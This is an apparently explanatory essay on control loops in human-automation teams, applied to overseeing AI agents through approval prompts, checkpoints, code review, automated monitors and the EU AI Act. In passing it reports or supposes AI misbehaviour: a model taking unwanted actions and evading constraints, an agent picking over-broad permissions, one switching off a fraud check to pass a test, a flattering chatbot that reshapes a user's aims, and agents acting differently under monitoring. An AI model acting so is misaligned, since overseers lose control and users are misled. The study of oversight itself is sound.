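An analysis in terms of loops or modes depends on accurate coding, which is harder than the neat tables make it look. In Woltjer and colleagues' scheme, checking a value against the plan counts as regulating, while watching a sensor counts as tracking. A pilot who glances at the airspeed could be doing either, and the recording doesn't show which.

Lindbom and colleagues provide an unusually open example, because they publish their arithmetic. They studied two groups of 11 fire officers who acted as the command staff for a simulated plane crash and a lorry accident. For every five minutes, an observer looked for four signs of the team's mode, and the team later answered nine questions. Each mode's score was:

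score = (signs observed ÷ 4) + (answers ÷ 9)

The mode with the highest score was taken as the team's control mode. For one five-minute period of the plane crash, the observer noted that the team sought no information, a sign of scrambled control, and that it followed a known procedure, a sign of tactical control. The observer could not see the other two signs. Adding the team's answers gave scores of 1/4 + 2.8/9 = 0.56 for scrambled control, 1/4 + 1.8/9 = 0.45 for tactical control and 0.42 for opportunistic control.

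But Lindbom and colleagues say it was difficult to tell a team that sought no information from one whose information seeking they could not observe. If the observer had chosen the second description, the score for scrambled control would have fallen to 0.31, and the same five minutes would have counted as tactical, the second-highest mode, instead of scrambled, the lowest. They acknowledge that they had not tested whether different observers would agree.

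Stanton and colleagues tested this by having a second researcher code three of their 24 recordings. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.79, which is encouraging, but a correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, not whether they match. If one observer always chose the mode just below the other's, the correlation would be perfect even though they never agreed.

Woltjer and colleagues reached full agreement by discussing their differences. This is normal in qualitative research and probably improved the definitions, but it doesn't show that another team would code the same flight the same way. Woltjer's team reports that the scheme settled quickly once they had chosen four loops. Hollnagel and Woods wrote that having several layers was crucial but the exact number was not. Designers can accept this flexibility, since they may only need to notice that nobody is checking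 the goal. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to compare the number of activities in each loop between studies.

### Description and prediction

The other common complaint is that these models describe what happened without predicting anything. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves call the driving model descriptive, and suggest adding mathematical models for particular functions, such as steering. Woltjer and colleagues also call ECOM a descriptive method, but they consider this an advantage over a checklist because ECOM shows how an action came about as well as whether the crew performed it.

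COCOM seems to predict that people with less time have less orderly control. The simulator studies can't test this because the coders used the crew's available time to decide its control mode, so a crew that felt rushed was likely to get a lower mode by definition. A fair test would have to vary the time independently and judge the mode from other signs, such as whether the crew compared its options.

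ECOM is more vulnerable to the complaint. Woltjer and colleagues found no clear pattern when they first plotted the A330 crews' long-term and short-term planning, and they refined the analysis until four strategies emerged. Simple counts also don't separate good crews from bad ones very well. Crews with higher scores tended to do less regulating for each planning activity, but crew 107 did the least and met only two of the six items on anticipation. It is reasonable to explore data this way to find an explanation, but confirming it requires data from other crews.

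An airline could test this explanation on new crews by training half of them to ask every few minutes, whatever else was going wrong, whether their destination was still the right one. If Woltjer and colleagues are right, these crews should consider other airports sooner and choose better between them. The experts' list would have to leave out which airport the crew chose. The airline should also check whether the extra question makes the crews slower to deal with the engines.

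## Oversight of AI agents as a division of control loops

A company that gives a long task to an AI agent has to decide which parts of control a person keeps. Hollnagel's four loops help lay out the choice, because someone or something has to run each of them. His team developed the loops for driving, and Woltjer and colleagues used them to code the work of airline crews. Applying them to AI agents is an extrapolation that still needs testing. The field studies of 2025 and 2026 count approvals, interruptions and review comments but don't code loops.

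### One migration, three arrangements

Suppose the online shop moves its order service to a new database overnight. The agent starts at 8 p.m. and copies the old orders until 1 a.m. It switches the service to the new database at 2 a.m. and finishes its tests and report at 4 a.m. At 6 a.m. the warehouse starts packing whatever the new database lists as awaiting dispatch.

The agent makes one mistake. Its copying command leaves out the column in the old database that marks cancelled orders, so 300 cancelled orders look as if customers were still waiting for them.

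The engineer could approve every action before it runs, review the work at checkpoints (one of them just before the switch), or review the finished result in the morning. The loops then fall to different parties:

| Loop | Its job in the migration | Approval of every step | Review at checkpoints | Review of the finished result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Deciding what must not go wrong, and whether to continue | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer beforehand, nobody during the run |
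| Monitoring | Planning the stages and following progress | Agent, unless the engineer also keeps track | Agent within a stage, engineer between stages | Agent |
| Regulating | Choosing commands and target values, such as the copying speed | Agent proposes, engineer decides | Agent | Agent |
| Tracking | Holding that speed and retrying failed writes | Copying program | Copying program | Copying program |

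Approving every step is the strictest arrangement against a single destructive command, but it keeps the engineer busy in the regulating loop. She sees a copying command that lists 24 columns, and nothing in it indicates that there should be 25. Some of the A330 crews had a similar problem when they kept planning for the engines and the descent while the weather closed their airport.

The arrangements also differ in what the engineer finds out and when:

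| | Approval of every step | Review at checkpoints | Review of the finished result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches her | The text of each command | A comparison of the two databases | The agent's report and the running service |
| How late | Before the action, but also before any effect is visible | Up to the length of a stage, here about five hours | Up to eight hours, plus the time until she reads it |
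| What she can still reverse | Whatever she refuses, and approved changes if the old data survive | Everything before the switch, since the shop still runs on the old database | Data that a backup preserves, but not parcels that have left |

At the checkpoint before the switch, she would see 1,200 orders awaiting dispatch in the old database and 1,500 in the new one. This check works only if ordinary software counts the orders. If the checkpoint shows only the agent's own summary, the missing column can be left out as easily as the refund setting was.

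A checkpoint can also come before a stage. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, uses "open-loop gap" to mean the lack of continuous feedback about what an agent is doing and why. He recommends that the agent present the sub-goals it has inferred so that a person can correct them before it acts. If the agent had to write "copy all orders that are awaiting dispatch", the engineer might think to ask how it recognises those orders. The proposal is conceptual, and he reports no test of it.

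Operators of power grids have a useful way to judge whether feedback comes too late. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe the Last Time To Decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If restoring the cancellation marks takes 40 minutes and packing starts at 6 a.m., the engineer has to decide by 5:20. The agent's report is ready in time, at 4 a.m., but if she doesn't read it until 8 a.m., she is 2 hours and 40 minutes late, however good the report is. The checkpoint before the switch leaves her more than three hours to decide.

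### How many actions a person can check

An agent that takes 600 actions an hour takes one every six seconds. If the engineer needs 30 seconds to examine an action, she can get through 120 in an hour:

share examined ≤ (3,600 ÷ 30) ÷ 600 = 120 ÷ 600 = 20%

This share is a maximum, because it allows for no breaks or second looks. It falls to 4% if she oversees five such agents at once. If the agent waits for her each time, she can examine everything, but checking eight hours' worth of actions (4,800) takes 40 hours. She could also keep up with one agent by spending six seconds on each action, which is enough time to click a button but hardly enough to notice that a column is missing.

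Checking a fifth of the actions may be enough if that fifth includes the irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 600 actions an hour would take about five irreversible ones, which the engineer could examine in under three minutes. The estimate is rough because Claude itself classified the actions and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data.

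More importantly, whether an action can be reversed depends on what happens next. The faulty copying command was reversible when the agent ran it, and it did no harm until the warehouse acted on the result. Software that sent only irreversible actions to the engineer would have let the command run without review.

Most of this arithmetic doesn't apply to checkpoints, because the engineer examines the state of the databases instead of the actions that produced it, and comparing two counts takes no longer after 4,800 actions than after 48.

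### What people do with approval prompts

The most detailed published figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Permission prompts belong to the regulating loop and plans to the higher monitoring loop, so people seem to engage more with the higher one. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more errors there, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command does, including matters of taste.

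A high approval rate may also mean that most commands are harmless. To find out what people do with a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

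The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier refused would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. But Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product, and the testers' own code was not at risk. The comparison also leaves out how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters to its users.

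Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue and describes users who run the agent in an isolated environment or turn the prompts off. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

People oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

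That would be a move from regulating to monitoring, which is a reasonable interpretation. However, someone who has switched off approvals has few other ways to correct the agent, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

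The agent can close part of the control loop itself by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps only with what the agent recognises as uncertain, and the database agent did not recognise any uncertainty about the column it left out.

### What happens to the review of finished work

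Code review is the best-documented case of people checking an agent's finished work. A pull request ends the agent's task, but for the project it is a checkpoint before release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. The company roughly reached the target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

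Monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
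| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares start from about the same month as the growth in volume, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89), while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The reviewers did more work but still fell behind, much as the engineer does when the agent takes an action every six seconds.

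He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on it. Its results show what can happen to review when output doubles, but other firms may manage the increase differently.

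Review also appears limited in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and agents had written 72% of the existing review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In both cases, somebody may have read the code without recording it.

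*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human review tends to decline as signs of AI automation increase. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so review rates may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it.

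With practice, reviewers also seem to approve more of agents' code and comment on it less. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

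Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. The argument is weak because comments are a poor measure of inspection. A careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved. Their finding about delay is easier to apply. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and in the migration a 13.5-hour wait would put the review far past the last time to decide.

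### Handing the monitoring to other software

If people can't keep up with the agent, the obvious remedy is to have software monitor it. Software can examine all 600 actions in an hour, and in Anthropic's test the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. In one case at the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude selected a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected that the role exceeded the request.

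Such software also saves people time by interrupting them less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says that only about 7% of chats under its automated review interrupt the user. Both companies present this as a benefit, and for routine work it probably is, but the person also hears much less about what the agent is doing.

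A classifier that judges one action at a time still works in the regulating loop. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company encountered this problem with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. During internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

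In Hollnagel's terms, OpenAI moved its check from single steps towards the monitoring loop. The user decides whether to continue after an alert, so targeting stays with a person. But the monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a constraint or safety boundary, which is narrower than checking whether the plan still serves its purpose. The database agent broke no rule when it left out the column, so such a monitor might not flag the omission.

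OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company does not report a catch rate, and it notes that the model might behave differently in a replay.

Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, objects to the whole approach because when software monitors the agent, a person still has to monitor the software, and "people monitoring automation that is monitoring automation creates new observability demands". He bases this on a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which automated systems could hide each other's faults. When one system compensated for another, it could put the aircraft in a state that was even harder for the crew to recover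 from. Alarms could miss a failure, or prompt the crew to do the wrong thing when nothing had failed.

The migration could run into similar trouble. Suppose the new database is running out of space and rejects some of the orders. The copying program retries each one until it succeeds, so the monitor records every order as arriving. At midnight, an hour before the copying is due to end, the space runs out, the retries fail and the engineer gets a call about a problem that has been growing for hours. Anthropic's auto mode has a comparable handover, since it goes back to asking the user to approve each step after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user must then take over at an awkward moment, with little recent practice, as Bainbridge warned.

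Rayo and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their analysis can't show how often one automated system corrects another's errors without incident. It also doesn't show that tired people would do better than a software monitor, and Anthropic's test suggests they would do much worse on single commands. Woods wants better displays, including diagrams of what each automated system will do next, rather than less automation.

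His objection is strongest when the monitor is itself an AI model. The engineer can't say exactly what such a monitor checks for, and it may miss the same problems the agent misses. An agent that behaves differently when monitored is even harder to oversee. A program that counts the orders in both databases is much cruder, but she knows exactly what it checks and what it would miss. For the migration, she might have a model monitor the individual commands, have the counting program block the switch if the totals differ, and review both results herself at the checkpoint. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, such as this migration, themselves.

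### The legal duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The shop's migration probably would not count as high-risk, but an agent that sorts job applications would. A law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

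*Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities belong to different loops. A stop button acts immediately on the lower loops, but the decision to press it has to come from monitoring or targeting, and the list sets no limit on how late the person can get the information for that decision. All three arrangements for the migration could therefore offer every ability on the list, even though the engineer can't call back the parcels when she overrides or stops the agent at 8 a.m.

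The word "reverse" has practical meaning only if the old state survives and the person learns of the mistake before others act on it. A developer who takes the duty seriously would work out how late a person can still decide to reverse each serious kind of error, and get the relevant feedback to someone before then. Software can supply that feedback, but a classifier that nobody watches would not be enough, because the list describes what people must be able to do.

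Human oversight may not be enough either. Simões-Marques cites a 2025 analysis by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which warns that such oversight cannot by itself ensure the safety of automated decisions. For the agent that sorts job applications, a better safeguard might be to hold every rejection for a day while software compares the rejected applicants with the job's stated requirements and a recruiter reviews the mismatches. Once the rejection letters have gone out, some applicants will take other jobs, and a later reversal will do little for them.

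## Whose goals a human-AI system pursues

A recruiter who reviews an AI agent's rejections has to judge them against a goal, such as hiring people who can do the job. In Hollnagel's model, the targeting loop sets these goals, but the model does not specify whose goals they are. This seldom matters for airline crews, because pilots, passengers and the airline all want a safe landing. In human-AI work, it is often unclear whose goals the system pursues, partly because people use the word "goal" for four different things.

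### Four senses of the word

An ascribed end is a goal that an observer attributes to a whole system to make sense of what it does. An assigned task is what someone has told a part of the system to do. A personal aim is an end that a human being holds. A behavioural tendency is the end that a machine's behaviour tends towards in practice, whatever its task and whatever anyone wanted. The online shop's checkout repair involved all four:

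| Sense | In the checkout repair | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed end | Selling goods and paying out the right amounts | See what the staff and software together keep correcting |
| Assigned task | Getting the checkout working as fast as possible | Read the instruction |
| Personal aim | A working shop, including correct refunds | Ask the engineer |
| Behavioural tendency | Unknown after one repair | Run the agent many times in varied situations |

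A single repair could reflect a tendency in the agent's behaviour towards a working shop, towards passing the checkout's automatic test, or towards proposals that the engineer will approve. An experiment could separate the first two by letting the agent pass the automatic test quickly if it switches off the fraud check. If the agent often switched it off, its behaviour would not be tending towards a working shop.

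A goal is also more than a result. The repair led to double refunds, but these were not a goal, because if someone had blocked them, neither the engineer nor the agent would have looked for another way to pay customers twice. When people or machines keep reaching the same result by different routes, calling that result their goal helps predict what they will do next.

### A crew's end and its members' aims

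The navigation teams that Hutchins studied are a good test of whether a goal ascribed to a system must also be held by some person. Someone who watches such a team for an hour can predict much of what it does by ascribing to it the goal of knowing the ship's position every three minutes. They can even predict that the team will look for another method when the gyrocompass fails. Yet the sailor at the alidade may want only to read the bearing correctly and finish the watch, and the plotter may want the lines of position to form a small triangle.

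On a navy ship, the officer in charge probably has exactly the goal that the observer ascribes to the team. The example therefore shows that an observer can identify the team's goal without finding anyone who holds it, but it doesn't show that nobody holds it.

Stronger support comes from the philosopher Christian List. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, cites formal results, some of them from his work with Philip Pettit, on how a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's attitude on an issue. An invented ship shows how this can happen. Its rule is to enter harbour if visibility is good, the tide is high enough and a tug is ready. Three officers vote on each condition separately:

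| | Good visibility? | Tide high enough? | Tug ready? | Should the ship enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the rule |

The ship enters the harbour, although every officer thinks it shouldn't. An observer on the shore would correctly predict its course by attributing to the crew the goal of entering harbour, which none of the three officers has. All three do want to follow the rule, so the crew's goal still depends on what its members want. The result would be the same if an AI system cast one of the votes.

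### The argument that the whole has the goals

The observer on the shore is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting its behaviour from them. List reports that Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. People and complex animals qualify, but a volcano doesn't, because physical laws explain it better.

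List uses the success of such predictions to argue that some groups really are agents. One can combine his argument with a conclusion that Gutoreva and colleagues draw about AI safety:

1. Nobody can explain what some human-AI systems do without ascribing a goal to the whole.
2. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, there is provisional reason to believe that it has the property.
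3. So there is provisional reason to believe that these systems have goals.
4. Alignment is a matter of which goals a system has.
5. So people should judge alignment on the whole, rather than on the AI alone.

List defends the second step, and he defends the first for firms and states. Economists, for example, explain firms by treating them as profit-maximising agents. Gutoreva and colleagues assert something close to the fifth step, because they locate alignment in the human-AI unit.

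The first step is true of fewer systems than it may seem. List points out that workers on strike act together without forming a new agent, because their individual aims and agreements explain what they do. The checkout repair looks similar, because the engineer's aim, the agent's instruction and the summary that passed between them explain what happened, and attributing a goal to the pair doesn't help us predict anything more.

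List and Pettit hold that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. The engineer and the AI agent could act, and their files represented the shop. But only the engineer had the goal of correct refunds, and nothing that guided the two of them jointly included it. At most, the pair had the goal of a working checkout. The company as a whole is a much better candidate for having goals of its own, because it has a refund policy, a budget and a list of complaints that staff must clear, and these go on guiding its behaviour when employees leave.

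The second step relies on a principle also used in physics, where people accept that gravity is real because they can't explain falling objects without it. List says this justification is provisional. He treats being predictable in this way as evidence that something meets the three conditions, whereas Dennett thinks it is all it takes to be an agent. An investigator who follows List therefore still has a reason to look inside an AI model whose behaviour is already easy to predict.

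Neither view is enough to determine which goal a system has when several goals predict the same behaviour. Until someone runs the test with the fraud check, "a working shop" and "a passed test" describe the agent's goal equally well. A component that concealed its goals would make the system's goal even harder to identify.

The argument is weakest in the move to the fifth step. A company can have goals while its employees and AI models have their own, so finding a goal in the whole is no reason to stop examining the parts. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves leave goal-setting and value judgements to the person. If they are right, the unit's goals come from the person, and an investigator has to examine the person to find them.

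The goals of a mixed human-AI group can also be harder to identify than those of a purely human one. List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people instead of electronics as the hardware, and he expects technology to blur the boundary between the two. But he notes that what a human group believes and wants depends entirely on its members, whereas an AI system's designers only influence what it does. If a company lets a model decide some matters, interviewing every employee might not reveal all the company's goals. Philosophers are still studying such groups. A 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, began with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

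### Wiener's warning

A part of a system can do exactly what its task requires and still defeat the purpose of the whole. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics, warned of this in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), comparing decision-making machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In the story, a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum from his son's employer as compensation for the son's death at the factory.

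Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. If the factory makes 15,000 bottles a day and sells 10,000, it will have 900,000 unsold bottles after 180 days. The program has done its assigned task perfectly, but that task never included making money from bottles, which is the goal anyone would ascribe to the factory.

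Wiener argued that we should expect trouble whenever two very different agents work towards a common purpose and communication about that purpose is incomplete. He also distinguished know-how, the skill of achieving a purpose, from "know-what", the skill of choosing one. A faster bottling program, for example, adds only to know-how.

Woods gives the warning a slightly different meaning when he applies it to AI agents. He says a literal-minded machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it takes actions that would be right in a different situation. The bottling program, by contrast, could have complete information about the factory and the market and still overproduce, because its task doesn't mention sales. The shop has had both problems, an incomplete task in the checkout repair and wrong data about cancelled orders in the database migration. A fuller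 instruction is the natural remedy for the incomplete task but not for the wrong data.

Wiener limited the charge of literal-mindedness to machines that can't learn. AI models can often work out what people mean from incomplete instructions, but he had a different worry about machines that learn, which he illustrated with the genie that a fisherman releases from a bottle. Such a machine need not decide as its owners would have. He gave the example of a chess machine that learns. If its designers build in the rules of chess as fixed constraints, it can learn new tactics and will still play chess. If they don't, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else. Its behavioural tendency then departs from the assigned task, so wording the task better may not help.

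### A person who only relays

Suppose a support worker at a shop pastes each complaint into a chatbot and sends the reply unchanged. The shop wants her to treat customers fairly, and she wants to clear her queue by five o'clock. The model tends to offer a voucher, even to customers entitled to a refund.

A developer who tests only the model may consider this a minor fault, because a person is supposed to correct the drafts. The test can't show that nobody corrects them, or that customers take each reply as the company's decision. It also can't show why she relays them, which has to do with the length of her queue.

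A support desk may avoid giving refunds because its worker relays replies from a model that avoids them. A manager who looks only at the desk as a whole might reasonably send the worker on a course about customers' rights. Replacing her with someone else who relays the model's replies would not change them, but replacing the model would. The manager can trace the tendency to the model only by examining the worker and the model separately. Wiener wrote, of human beings, that whatever is used as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the ...". Gutoreva and colleagues call such a worker's state a hollowed mind, in which someone still looks productive but has lost the judgement needed to govern their own tools.

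The worker still has aims and could start reading the drafts tomorrow. Relaying them is how she works now, and a shorter queue might be enough to change that.

### An AI that only answers questions

Suppose the shop's purchasing department asks a model every Monday how many kettles to stock to keep the risk of running out that week below 1%. The shop sells 100 kettles a week on average, and the model correctly answers 130. The ordering software then buys 130 kettles without subtracting those left over from the week before. The surplus grows by about 30 a week and reaches about 780 after half a year.

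No test of the model will find this fault, because every answer was right. The model has no tools and can't order anything, so a safety review might well classify it as harmless. But the company does much of what a scaffold does for an AI agent, because it carries out the model's answers and asks a new question the next week. If the company also gave the model the current stock level each week, the feedback loop would be complete, and a mistake in one answer could affect the next.

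Looking only at the whole, on the other hand, can hide how much each part contributes to a problem. Suppose the model also overestimates, giving 145 when the right answer is 130. The surplus is now about 45 kettles a week, or 1,170 after half a year. The warehouse records show only the total, so someone has to check the model's answers separately to discover that the ordering procedure causes two thirds of the surplus and the model one third. This also matters outside the company, since the same model may be overestimating for other customers whose ordering procedures are sound.

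Wiener discussed a much larger version of this case. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a machine that would advise a state on all its political decisions. Wiener thought the machine far too crude to seize power, but he feared that people would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. His belief that the machine was too crude is no longer reassuring, but the effect of a machine's answer still depends on who acts on it and what they want.

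### A person whose aims shift

The last case is harder because the user's goals, which are the standard of comparison, change. A teacher starts using a chatbot to prepare for a job as head of department. It praises her ideas about teaching software, and she comes back to them more and more often. After eight months of daily conversation, she wants to leave teaching and start a company, and the chatbot is helping her write the business plan.

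An evaluator who tests the model on single conversations will probably find it helpful, since each answer serves the aim the user expressed that day. Slightly too much enthusiasm in one answer would hardly count as a fault, but the evaluator can't see its effect over 240 days in any single conversation.

An evaluator who treats the teacher and the chatbot as one unit may be even more satisfied. The two agree, work efficiently, and are making progress towards what she now wants. If success means achieving the person's aims, a system that changes those aims to fit its own suggestions will score well. Gutoreva and colleagues worry that users absorb AI-generated preferences into their self-image. But if the AI counts as part of the self, as they recommend, it is hard to say that anything outside the teacher has influenced her. They do want her to keep critical control, but to check whether she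 has, an evaluator must look at her separately from the chatbot.

Solé and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, which they call the humanbot. A person and an AI become closely coupled while the person's ability to monitor and correct the exchange weakens, for example through isolation or attachment to a constantly encouraging AI. Errors then grow. They stress that this can happen to highly intelligent people. Their account and that of Gutoreva and colleagues are both theoretical, so neither shows how common the problem is.

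People's aims also change for good reasons, and the teacher may be right to leave. People would not usually accuse a friend of misalignment for encouraging her for eight months. One check is whether she learned something, such as that schools would pay for her software, or only received praise. Another is to compare records from many users. If teachers, nurses and accountants with different starting aims all drift towards founding companies, the model's tendency is a more likely explanation than self-discovery. A researcher would need a comparison group who talked about their careers with other people, because ambitions may drift that way without a chatbot.

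### Tool or agent

Classifying the AI as a tool or an agent does not settle such cases, because the kettle model and the voucher-writing chatbot could be the same model. Calling it a tool suggests that all the goals belong to its users, while calling it an agent suggests that it has goals of its own. Whether either word is informative depends on which sense of "goal" is meant.

The definitions of an agent also disagree. For software companies, tools and a loop are enough. List's three conditions are about beliefs, goals and action, and he allows that some weaker AI systems may be better described as advanced tools. Solé and colleagues define agency by survival:

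agency = how strongly a system's expected viability depends on its own way of choosing actions

Viability here means distance from breakdown. The shop scores high on this measure because bad purchasing could ruin it. The kettle model scores low if its vendor will keep running it no matter what it answers. But its exaggeration is just as expensive despite the low score, so a company can't use this measure to decide how closely to watch a model.

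For that purpose, a better test is whether the assigned task is enough to predict what the AI will do. Someone who knows the question and the sales figures can predict a correct kettle answer, so calling that model a tool does no harm. Predicting the vouchers requires knowing something about the model that is in neither its instructions nor the worker's aims. In that respect it makes sense to treat the chatbot as an agent, even though it only writes text and a person presses "send". Whether an AI counts as an agent in this sense can change with the task, and it implies nothing about consciousness or moral standing. List likewise treats being a moral agent as a further, more demanding condition.

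Calling software an agent risks encouraging its owners to blame it, but calling it a tool discourages people from testing for tendencies that nobody assigned. Wiener thought it was contradictory to want a machine that was both perfectly obedient and perfectly intelligent. He compared this to slave owners wanting slaves who were clever enough to be useful but also completely subservient. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have directed his Roman master's actions instead of obeying his wishes, and a visitor who asked only about their legal relationship would not have noticed.

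## Where errors arise and who answers for them

The online shop's engineer approved the repair that caused the double refunds, so she is the easiest person to blame. "Human error" is an accurate label, since a different decision would have prevented the harm. Woods and others in his tradition treat the label as the start of an inquiry, because it does not explain why a competent person approved the repair.

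Their working assumption is that people do what makes sense to them, given what they know and are trying to achieve at the time. The engineer was dealing with a broken checkout, and her summary mentioned only that. The approval screen gave her no reason to open the file comparison that night. In hindsight it looks like a warning she ignored, because everyone now knows that the refund setting mattered. The nurses who followed misleading predictions in Morey and colleagues' experiment were likewise responding to the most prominent thing on their display.

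Assuming that the engineer's behaviour made sense affects whether the shop retrains her or changes the approval screen. The shop can decide by showing the same summary to other engineers. If most of them would approve it too, her replacement will make the same mistake. The assumption is sometimes wrong because some people are negligent, and an investigator who always concludes that the behaviour made sense isn't testing whether it did.

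### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise is an event in which a machine does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. In a 1997 handbook chapter that drew largely on airline cockpits, Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings attributed such events to a combination of three conditions: the machine can act without an immediate command, its operators have gaps in their understanding of it, and its displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Operators are rarely surprised by a machine that acts on its own if they can see what it is about to do.

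Many surprises involve mode confusion, in which an operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, so that the same input has a different effect. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation is that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered 33, while the autopilot was in a mode where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet per minute, the intended angle would have given

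14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

The aircraft therefore descended about four times as fast as the crew intended, with nothing broken in the autopilot.

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists four design flaws, identified by Leveson and colleagues, that can lead to mode confusion. The user may misread the interface, or the machine may change mode without an explicit command. The machine may also behave the same way in all but one or two modes, or fail to show that its mode has changed. AI agents can have similar flaws. A developer may approve a command that deletes real customer records because they think the agent is connected to the test database rather than the live one.

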